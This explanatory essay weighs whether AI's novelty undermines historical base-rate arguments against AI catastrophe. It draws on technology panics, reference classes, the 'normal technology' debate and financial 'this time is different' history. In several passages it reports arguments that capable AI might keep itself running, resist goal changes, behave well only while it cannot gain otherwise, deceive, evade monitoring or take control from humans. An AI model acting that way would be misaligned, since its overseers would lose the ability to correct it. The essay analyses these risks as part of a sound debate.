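# Does the claim that AI is unprecedented defeat historical base rates?

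## What is the argument from base rates, and how is novelty meant to answer it?

Proponents of the argument from base rates conclude that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably not cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They point out that people have feared many technologies and none has destroyed humanity, so a forecast that AI will do so should start from a very low probability. Their opponents answer that AI differs too much from earlier technologies for that history to apply.

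Suppose a commuter's train ran late on 10 of the last 200 working days. Those 200 days are a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set, which here is 10 times in 200, or 5%. With no other information, the commuter should put the chance of a late train tomorrow at about 5%. Then a colleague says that heavy snow is due overnight, so the last 200 days, which were all dry, are no guide. This is a novelty claim, meaning a claim that a case differs so much from past cases that their record does not apply to it. The colleague's claim is sensible because snow delays trains. It would be silly to make the same claim because the carriages had new seats, since seats don't affect whether a train is late.

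### The argument from past technologies

In steps, the argument runs:

1. People feared many earlier technologies as catastrophic.
2. None of those technologies destroyed humanity.
3. AI belongs with those technologies.
4. So AI will probably not destroy humanity.

*Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, states the argument clearly. Andreessen writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic, which he defines as a contagious belief that the technology will destroy society or the world. He adds that AI is a computer program like any other, and that people own and control it as they do other technologies. Most of his case that AI won't cause extinction rests on this likeness, not on the history of panics. He argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come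 alive than a toaster will. He grants that many technologies did do harm and that a panic can begin with a legitimate concern. Fortune (2023) noted that AI is core to many of the startups Andreessen invests in, which is a reason to check his premises, though not to reject them.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote of the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). He added that AI had developed more slowly than people predicted, which left time to build in safeguards. That second point has become much less convincing. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, collects the predictions: a British prime minister's warning, after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European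 civilization, and the scholar Hans Morgenthau's declaration in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a nuclear war. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a similar list, which includes pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming. Shermer and Mueller count predictions of doom, while Andreessen counts technologies, so a reply that works against one count may fail against the other.

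The historical examples also support the argument less than they appear to. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron offers six failed forecasts as evidence that people overestimate the harm new technologies will do. Four come from people who thought a technology would amount to little: Ken Olsen on home computers, Clifford Stoll and Paul Krugman on the internet, and Steve Ballmer on the iPhone. Those mistakes are evidence that well-placed people underrate new technology, which if anything helps the pessimists. Only the other two are fears that did not come true: the 1946 warning from Einstein's committee that nuclear weapons would destroy civilization, and the 1960s panic over automation.

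Even the nuclear example is awkward, since a fear can be reasonable and still not come true. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dismisses extinction by AI but treats global nuclear war as a real existential threat.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects more generally that a hand-picked false alarm provides almost no evidence, because everybody already knew that some alarms are false. To get a usable base rate, one would also have to count the dangers people underestimated, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline, and show that false alarms outnumber them. Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could.

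None of this changes the fact that no technology has destroyed humanity. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher who is himself worried about AI, compiled the wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labor that killed the largest shares of the world's population. Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, about two a century. Steinhardt concludes that the mere presence of technology cannot push the risk of such catastrophes far above that rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused even one of this smaller size.

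### The reply that AI is new

A pessimist who calls AI unprecedented can accept all of this history. They deny only that AI belongs with the earlier technologies, and the conclusion from base rates does not follow without that premise.

Both the argument from base rates and the reply from novelty came up at a hearing at the House of Commons of Canada in November 2025. Hardy, a member of Parliament, recalled that scientists had once said a person traveling by car at 100 km an hour would die, and asked what was so different now, after a hundred years of new technology. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, agreed that many of the people who raised past alarms were wrong, but said that some were right, as with nuclear weapons. He then said that a system able to do general thinking, and so to "automate the process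 of automation", is "different in kind".

Pessimists usually have three features in mind when they say this. AI can be an agent, something that selects actions in pursuit of goals over time with little step-by-step instruction, whereas a tool has effects only through a person's decision to use it. AI is software, so a system with access to enough computers could make working copies of itself. And the companies that build AI aim at systems that are much more capable than any human. With these features in place, the novelty argument has steps of its own:

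1. A record is a guide to a new case only if the new case resembles the old ones in whatever produced their outcomes.
2. Earlier technologies did nothing without a person's decision, did not multiply by themselves, and could not outthink the people in charge of them.
3. Those limits are part of the reason why none of them destroyed humanity.
4. AI lacks those limits, or soon will.
5. So the record of earlier technologies is a poor guide to AI.

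Andreessen rejects the claim that AI lacks the limits of earlier technologies when he says that AI has no goals. But an optimist could accept that AI has all these new features and still deny that the old limits kept people safe. Perhaps humanity survived its earlier inventions because people notice trouble and adapt, in which case they may adapt to AI too. So the pessimist also has to show that the new features affect the outcome. At the same hearing, Bourgon tried to do this for agency, which a power loom lacks. He said that a capable system pursuing almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, acquire resources and resist having its goal changed, because each of these helps it reach the goal.

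The conclusion is also modest, because it removes one ground for confidence without replacing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if people rush into building smarter-than-human AI, the most likely outcome is that it consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end. Even if the historical record is a poor guide, they need a separate argument about how such systems would behave to conclude that extinction is likely.

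### The rejoinder that people have said this before

Optimists have an answer to the novelty claim, and City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been* has it in two sentences. People who fear an innovation dismiss past examples because, they say, "this time is different", and in hindsight it never is. Miron makes the same move about catastrophe: this time might be different, but he would bet against it. In steps:

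1. People who raised earlier alarms also said that their case was different.
2. They were wrong.
3. The claim that AI is different is another claim of this sort.
4. So it is probably wrong too.

This rejoinder has the same form as the original argument, but it concerns claims about technologies instead of the technologies themselves. It therefore applies however strange AI may be. Many people have called earlier technologies unprecedented, and their record bears on how far to trust the same claim about AI.

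The rejoinder, though, bears directly on the person claiming novelty and only indirectly on AI. If the commuter's colleague has wrongly forecast snow ten times this winter, the commuter should discount the eleventh forecast but also look out of the window. Once the street is white, the colleague's record hardly matters. Similarly, the rejoinder has the most weight where nobody can inspect the alleged novelty, and it loses weight as people learn whether AI systems really do pursue goals, copy themselves and outperform humans. For now, people can check this only in part, because much of what pessimists fear concerns systems that do not exist yet.

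The examples behind the rejoinder also weaken it. City AM cites mechanical mills, a knitting frame, the Luddites, electronic stock trading and a "digital divide" in access to the internet, none of which raised fears of human extinction. Andreessen also uses the phrase "this time is different" about unemployment, and in his passage on extinction he compares AI to a toaster instead. A long run of mistaken fears about jobs is some evidence that people exaggerate, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, which is a different outcome with a different mechanism.

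Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* offers a closer precedent. It compares Yudkowsky to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) and warned more than fifty years ago that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". The famines he predicted never arrived. There were also earlier alarms about AI itself. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes how Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of the field, warned about thinking machines in the 1950s and 1960s. The reviewer in The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

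Pessimists can also appeal to the track record of the people making the claims. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Rutger Bregman (2026) compares people who called AI a dead end with people who expected it to keep improving fast, and finds that the second group has forecast far better. For example, he cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots. This is good evidence that such forecasters understand how AI's abilities grow. But as Bregman concedes, the record is about abilities, and a forecaster can be right about those and wrong about extinction.

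Mueller notes that people who put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% can say, if humanity survives, that they were 90% right. A single outcome cannot refute such a forecast, so warnings about AI will be harder to count as failures than Morgenthau's prediction, which he stated as a certainty.

### Three things novelty could do to a record

If the pessimists are right that AI is new in a way that matters, the effect on the base rate depends on how it is new. People on both sides often don't say which kind of newness they mean.

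Novelty might make the old record irrelevant. If the railway closes the commuter's line and opens another with a signaling system that nobody has used before, the 200 days are no guide to the new line, and the commuter has to reason from how the signals work. Bourgon's phrase "different in kind" suggests something like this for AI. On this reading, the low base rate no longer applies, but no high one replaces it, just as losing the record gives the commuter no reason to expect to be late.

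Novelty might instead only weaken the record as evidence. A new driver on the old line is a reason to hold the 5% less firmly, and perhaps to move it a little, but not to discard it. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, takes roughly this view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Freitas-Groff writes that superhuman AGI is "in a real sense unprecedented", but that it fits loosely into several classes of past events, and that we can start from their frequencies and then adjust for what is new.

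The last possibility is that novelty makes a different record relevant. None of the last 200 days had snow, but the railway has run in snow before. If the train was late on 6 of the last 10 snowy mornings, the commuter now has a base rate of 60%. Steinhardt reasons about AI in this way. He finds that technology as such has a clean record, so he asks what did cause the great die-offs of humans and other species. The main causes he identifies include self-replicating organisms that their victims had not adapted to, and coordinated groups of humans seeking resources, land or power. AI can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and developers can train AI systems to coordinate. The features that distinguish AI from ordinary technologies therefore place it in classes with worse records.

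Freitas-Groff calculated starting probabilities of extinction from several reference classes, and the weighted averages differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and supernovas, give about 0.005% over fifty years. Species that a newly dominant and more intelligent species drove to extinction give about 7%. Threatening inventions of the past, the class that optimists prefer, give about 4%. There have been too few such inventions to rule out a risk of a few percent, and Freitas-Groff warns that this figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, since nobody has observed a human extinction.

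Critics call the resulting exchange "reference-class tennis", in which each side cites the class it prefers and nobody changes their mind. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes fit better than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a forecaster must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. A high estimate relies on the class of animals that had to live alongside humans.

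## Is AI a normal technology or something without precedent?

Two works from 2025 argue the opposing answers most fully. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no earlier technology is a guide to a machine smarter than its makers. People learned to handle electricity by making mistakes with it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would survive the equivalent mistake with such a machine.

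### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second try

The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of mental work. As *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarizes it, Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who builds superintelligence with current or foreseeable methods will cause human extinction, however careful the company, and they call for a worldwide halt to large-scale AI development. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

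1. Developers train an AI on tasks they can grade, in settings where it cannot cause a disaster.
2. The AI ends up with aims that earn good grades but differ slightly from what the developers wanted.
3. It later becomes far more capable and gains options that it never had in training.
4. With those options, the small difference in aims produces very different behavior.
5. If one of the options is to take control from humans, nobody can correct the mistake afterward.

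*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which criticizes the argument, reconstructs it in much the same way. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained the shift in behavior with an example from human evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat healthily because of what was available. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos. Someone who had watched only the ancestors might have concluded from their diets that humans want nutrition.

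Engineers usually deal with surprises like this by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before an AI is able to kill everyone and a time after. In a comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a defender of the argument described the difference as between "you can observe your failures and learn from them" and "failure kills the observer". Developers can run as many tests as they like beforehand, but only on systems that could not have taken over.

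Space probes pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since nobody can go and repair one. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) gives the example of the Mars Observer, which cost $813 million. Its controllers lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidizer vapors, which built up in the feed lines during eleven months without gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add the Castle Bravo nuclear test, which had three times the yield its designers expected because they did not know that lithium-7 would take part in the reaction.

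Humanity survived these failures, and it also built reactors that work and spacecraft that came back. *A non-review* complains that the book leaves out these successes. Leaving them out would make sense if AI had a single fatal threshold. The book compares this threshold to the top of a ladder that people climb in the dark, where each rung brings a larger reward until the last one explodes and kills everyone. The objection is that experience with AI so far does not suggest such a ladder. Defenders of the book answer that gradual progress does not help, because developers must still extrapolate from systems that could not kill everyone to one that can.

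In a passage quoted by a commenter under *Irretrievability*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that developers must get AI right on the first try that matters with the claim that they cannot learn anything from experiments and failures before then. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, and Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from trial and error.

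The argument therefore depends on how closely the last AI system that could not take over resembles the first that could. If they would behave alike, ordinary testing works and the Mars Observer is a poor comparison. But if the earlier system behaves well only because it cannot yet gain anything by behaving badly, testing it will wrongly suggest that the later one is safe.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect continuity

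*AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, April 2025) calls AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Technologies as important as electricity and the internet are also normal in this sense. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others see AI as an agent instead.

*AI as Normal Technology* first argues that AI will change society slowly, over decades, because a new ability has to pass through several stages before it has much effect. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides for the paper.

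| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products that use the methods | An AI code editor | Unreliability; workplace knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | The time people need to learn and to change their habits |
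| Adaptation by society | Extreme personalization | Changes to organizations and laws |

Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing hiring and training. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam also came late, only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy.

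Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread slowest where errors do the most damage. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. There are good reasons for caution. The health-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help to a doctor who does not yet know the patient has it.

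They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they deny that the intelligence of different species can be measured on a single scale. They say the important property is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that modern humans have more of it than their ancestors because they have better knowledge and tools, though their brains are much the same. So they compare an AI system with people who use AI, and they expect it to far outdo those people on few real-world tasks.

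Kapoor and Narayanan still accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They describe loss of control as a two-step process. Capability first turns into power, and power then lets the system escape control. Pessimists doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead keep capable systems from acquiring power. They propose audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the security principle of giving a program only the access its task requires.

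"AI as Normal Technology" argues that market forces will push companies to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. It gives the example of self-driving cars, where Waymo had the best safety results and did well, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

Kapoor and Narayanan, though, do not support the argument from base rates. They think AI is a normal technology, but they also write that AI risk has "no useful reference class", which is consistent with their separate essay on risk probabilities. They decline to derive a low probability of catastrophe from the record of earlier technologies.

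### The replies

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Scott Alexander objects that Kapoor and Narayanan looked only at the most cautious users. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis predictors, but doctors started using ChatGPT on their own, and in one study 76% of them had used it in clinical decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in September 2025, in a guide on their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that people confuse access with use. A survey that found most doctors used AI had counted tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

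The two sides are partly counting different adopters, and the number of doctors who use AI hardly matters to the risk of catastrophe. The adopters who matter most in Alexander's account are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies can use their latest models immediately, with little regulation to slow them. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. Their evidence of slow adoption therefore mostly concerns organizations that play no part in the scenario Alexander fears.

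Alexander disagrees mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He thinks this could take AI far beyond human ability within a few years. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that less depends on it, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the system. For example, an AI cannot get permission to experiment on patients by redesigning itself. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

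The critics have the stronger argument about intelligence. Alexander notes that size, like intelligence, has no single definition, since it can mean height, weight or volume, yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay by a blogger writing as oliviahelens, addresses the comparison between AI and people who use AI. It recalls that after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. By around 2013 the human was adding nothing. Always counting a person and an AI as a single unit makes every improvement in the AI look like an improvement in the person.

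Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the machines' success at chess to speed, which they think matters little in most work. But speed does not explain all of AI's successes. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, humans had reached about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures when the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry. In any case, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the path to losing control in terms of capability and power, without using the word "intelligence", so rejecting the concept of intelligence does not make that path less likely.

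Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals for control are harder to dismiss. Alexander agrees that such measures would work while AI stays near the human level, and that they would buy time. He thinks they would fail against something far more capable, as a good password would against a determined foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies also have to check whether their own staff are loyal, a problem closer to alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that developers can examine the inside of a system they suspect, and that better AI will also be better at detecting deception.

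### Checking the predictions

In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Kapoor and Narayanan say they expect the world in 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". Labor market data have so far mostly matched that expectation. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires their essay but worries more about safety, observed in 2026 that unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was about average. He added that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

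Programming has changed much faster. In April 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared modest. By 2026, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, some companies wrote very little code by hand, and Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, had written about 90% of its own code. Anthropic is a tiny part of the economy, but AI companies are among the adopters whose speed matters most to Alexander. The 90% figure does not by itself show that recursive self-improvement has begun. Both sides expected the share of AI development done by AI to rise continuously but disagreed about how steeply.

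Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams with simple software tools. oliviahelens says this prediction is already on its way to being false. She cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public and trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. If the trend continues, the models will match the best forecasters by mid-2027. Because the prediction allows for a tie, it will fail only if AI clearly outperforms humans, which would happen soon afterward if the trend kept going.

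Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted that AI would not outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In response, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, an objection Kapoor and Narayanan had already made to earlier experiments. The essay also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots. Those cases involve serious harm to the person, but they include no comparison with trained human persuaders, so the prediction remains untested.

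Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone gave it important ones, and that bad behavior would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign. A small test came in the summer of 2025, when, as the AI Futures Project recounts, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its developer, xAI, took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Around the same time, xAI was one of four companies to sign Defense Department contracts worth $800 million in total. People kept control of Grok and shut it down, as Kapoor and Narayanan predicted, but the public failure did not keep xAI out of military work.

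### Spreading normally and staying under control

"Normal" can mean that AI will spread through society as earlier technologies did, or that people will be able to control it as they controlled those technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan believe both, but they support them with largely separate arguments. They write in the AI as Normal Technology guide that one can coherently accept one set and reject the other. Thompson, for example, agrees with them about jobs but disagrees about the danger from cyberattacks and biological weapons.

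How fast a technology spreads is a poor sign of how dangerous it is. According to the guide, the mobile game Pokémon Go gained its first users at least as fast as ChatGPT did, yet it was no threat to humanity. Nuclear weapons have spread to only nine countries in about eighty years, and nobody takes this as evidence that they are harmless. Adoption figures count users, working hours and jobs, but whether people can control an advanced AI depends on whether it would act against them if it had the chance and whether they could stop it. A low unemployment rate is little evidence about either. Pessimists also expect the economy to stay fairly ordinary until someone builds a system capable of taking over.

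Slow adoption would still help with control by giving institutions time to notice problems and organizations a chance to test a system before they trust it with more. But this helps only if the danger comes through ordinary adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in a May 2026 reply to Thompson that an attacker can use AI to do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt it. Their case for safety from attackers depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do.

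Kapoor and Narayanan have a good precedent in fuzzers, programs that search software for weaknesses on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers were freely available for years and mostly strengthened security, because defenders used them too. They admit that security was worse in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

An AI that turned against its developer would not have to wait for adoption either, because the developer would already be using it, perhaps to write code and do research, while hospitals were still deciding whether to buy it. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection also applies to testing in minor roles, since a system may behave well there because it has nothing to gain by behaving badly.

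Evidence about control has to come from other sources, such as attempts to catch systems that are trying to evade monitoring. Kapoor and Narayanan have themselves moved some way toward measuring control. They coauthored a paper, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), which proposes that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. A reliability score is more relevant to control than an adoption rate, but it only describes how a system behaves with its current powers.

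Earlier technologies also differed in how easy they were to control. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast transport with social media. When a car fails, people can usually tell what caused the harm, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises another difficulty. When machines took over physical work in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to mental work. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a similar shift toward supervising AI. But supervision is itself mental work, and in earlier transitions the supervisors could outthink the machines.

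If AI is normal only in how it spreads, the history of electricity is a reasonable guide to how long AI will take to raise productivity, but a much weaker guide to whether people will stay in control of it.

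## How often has "this time is different" been right?

Even if the history of electricity is a poor guide to whether people can control AI, optimists can still reply that people have called many things unprecedented and been wrong. The strength of that reply depends on how often such claims have been wrong. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where investors have said "this time is different" for decades and economists have studied what happened next.

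### Claims that a crisis could not happen again

In *This Time Is Different* (2009), the economists Reinhart and Rogoff use the title phrase for a firm belief that financial crises happen to other people, in other countries and at other times. People who hold this belief think they have learned from past mistakes and that the old rules for valuing assets no longer apply. Reinhart and Rogoff studied eight centuries of crises in 66 countries and concluded that experts made such claims each time and were wrong. They give five examples from the past hundred years.

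| Boom | Why people thought it was different | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to developing countries, 1920s | There would never be another world war, and these countries had little debt | The largest wave of defaults in history |
| Lending to Latin America, 1970s | Commodity prices were high, and banks would watch borrowers more closely than bondholders had | Defaults by Mexico and well over a dozen other countries |
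| Asia, mid-1990s | High savings, careful budgets and no remembered crises | Currency collapses and deep recessions |
| Latin America, 1990s | Lenders held bonds, which are harder to renegotiate than bank loans | Crises from Mexico in 1994 to Argentina's $95 billion default |
| United States, 2000s | Globalization, better monetary policy and new kinds of securities | The most severe financial crisis since the Great Depression |

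Many of these differences were real. Asian households did save a great deal, and a government does find it harder to renegotiate with thousands of bondholders than with a few banks. But they left a common cause of crises in place. In a 2009 Carnegie Council talk about the book, *This Time Is Different*, Rogoff identified heavy short-term borrowing as the theme that unites several kinds of crisis. Someone who borrows short-term must keep replacing old loans with new ones, which works until lenders lose confidence. The features that reassured investors often had little effect on that risk.

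Sometimes a feature only looks new because nobody has compiled its history. *This Time is Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2008) gives the example of domestic debt, the money a government owes under its own country's laws, which people wrongly took for a recent development. Figures on it were so scarce that Reinhart and Rogoff had to compile them themselves. They found that governments' debts to their own citizens had been of the same order of magnitude as their foreign debts.

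None of this gives a success rate for the claim. Reinhart and Rogoff started from crises and looked back at what people had been thinking, and they write that their examples are not intended as a catalog. An investor who correctly said that a country was different would be unlikely to appear among them. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, the business scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch illustrate the problem with racehorses. If most Triple Crown winners ate more oats than vegetables, that is no reason to feed a horse oats, because the horses that finished last may have eaten the same.

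Reinhart and Rogoff's history also includes many cases in which things did change. France defaulted about every 30 years until 1800 and then stopped. Rogoff said that countries "graduate" from serial default as they grow rich, but not from banking crises. So a nineteenth-century investor would have been right to think that France had outgrown default, but wrong to think that it had outgrown banking crises.

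The best-known estimate of a success rate comes from the fund manager John Templeton, who called "this time it's different" the four most dangerous words in investing. The investor Howard Marks (2019), in a memo called *This Time It's Different*, quotes a New York Times article from October 1987 in which Templeton conceded that people who say things are different are right 20% of the time. The warning became famous because the US stock market fell 22% in a day, eight days after the article appeared. But the 20% was an impression, and the article mentions no list of claims from which Templeton could have calculated it.

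A list of such claims would be hard to score anyway. Marks's 1996 memo *Will It Be Different This Time?* collected statements from executives who thought the American economy might escape its usual cycle of boom and recession. The chairman of Amoco saw no reason the recovery couldn't last until the turn of the century. It did, and a recession came in 2001. Others said the business cycle was tame, and the recession proved them wrong. Whether the optimists were right therefore depends on which claim one scores. Marks added that the hard part of applying Templeton's estimate is knowing which one time in five is the exception.

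Templeton's written rule does not help with that. Firstlinks' *Are these the four most-costly words in investing?* quotes the rule, under which it is a mistake for an investor to say "this time is different" when the situation is "virtually a repeat of an earlier situation". An investor can apply the rule only by already knowing whether the situation is a repeat, which is what people disagree about.

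### Counting booms

Economists have counted price booms more carefully than anyone has counted claims that "this time is different". *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tested the economist Eugene Fama's view that nobody can reliably identify a bubble in advance. It found 40 booms since 1928 in which a US industry's share prices at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. Prices then fell by 40% or more within two years in 21 of those booms, but not in the other 19.

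Some of the booms that did not crash went on to produce large gains for investors. Health stocks more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, and then rose by over 65% a year for another three years. Even in the booms that crashed, prices climbed a further 30% on average before they peaked. But larger booms were more likely to crash. An industry that had beaten the market by 50% over two years had a 20% chance of crashing. At 100% the chance was 53%, and at 150% it was 80%.

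The 40 booms also came from well under 40 separate historical events. Four of them, in software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment, were part of the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues adjust their statistics for this clustering.

The problem is much worse for the market as a whole, where there is only one price series to study. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) identifies 65 episodes in which US share prices doubled within three years. Within the next five years, prices lost the whole gain in 10 of these episodes and doubled again in 7. At least 48 of the 65 therefore had neither outcome.

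These 65 cases overlap because Goetzmann and colleagues start a new three-year period every month. If the market doubles over the three years from January 1926, it will probably also double over the three years from February and from March. One long boom is therefore counted many times, and so is the crash that ends it. Goetzmann and colleagues warn that the 10 reversals and 7 further doublings may come from only one or two episodes, and they call odds calculated from such numbers "anecdote, not evidence".

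A lower threshold gives more cases and makes continued growth look more common. Prices rose by at least half over three years in 394 overlapping episodes. Within five years, 144 of these were followed by another rise of the same size and 50 by a full reversal. Goetzmann and colleagues also repeated the industry study with data from 1871 to 1938 and again found that booms on average did not lead to crashes. Large gains and large losses both became more likely after a boom.

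These studies offer some support to people who doubt that a boom must end as earlier booms did, since they put the chance of a crash after a large industry boom at about one half. But neither study recorded what anyone said. A doubling in price is at best a sign that investors expected the future to be better than the past, and some of them may never have thought that anything was new. The crash rate is therefore not an estimate of how often novelty claims are true, and it can't be used to correct Templeton's 20%.

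### A record of disasters and a record of safety

Investors who said "this time is different" expected to avoid the next crisis even though crises had been common, whereas pessimists about AI dismiss a record of safety.

Reinhart and Rogoff's history therefore gives little support to the idea that people exaggerate new dangers. The investors and officials in it explained away an old danger, often while profiting from the boom. An AI company that said its product could not cause a disaster, because its engineers had learned from everyone else's mistakes, would fit that pattern much better than Yudkowsky and Soares do. So would an optimist who said that humans are different and so dismissed the record of species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

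Optimists about AI can still use the financial examples to argue that fear of AI may be mistaken. The people in Reinhart and Rogoff's examples wrongly believed that their own time was special, and frightened people can make that mistake as easily as confident ones. Marks (2025) writes in *Is It a Bubble?*, a memo about AI stocks, that newness plays a huge part in bubbles because there is "no history to restrain the imagination". He is writing about people who expect to get rich, but the lack of history also fails to restrain the imagination of people who expect AI to kill them.

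Templeton's 20% is not even a rough guide for AI. Claims that a financial crisis could not happen this time usually failed because the causes of crises usually remained. How often markets change is not evidence of how often a new technology differs from older ones in a way that matters to human survival.

### When the technology really was new

Technology offers closer precedents, and many of them support claims of novelty. Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They chose the innovations for their importance, whether or not a bubble followed, which avoids the mistake in the racehorse example. They then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent innovations.

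Radio was as new as its promoters said. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Its price, adjusted for dividends, did not recover until the 1960s, and by then the company made most of its money from television. An investor who bought the shares in 1929 because radio would change the world was right about radio but lost nearly everything. Cars had a similar history. Marks quotes Warren Buffett's observation that the car was probably the most important invention of its half-century, yet only three of about 2,000 American car companies survived.

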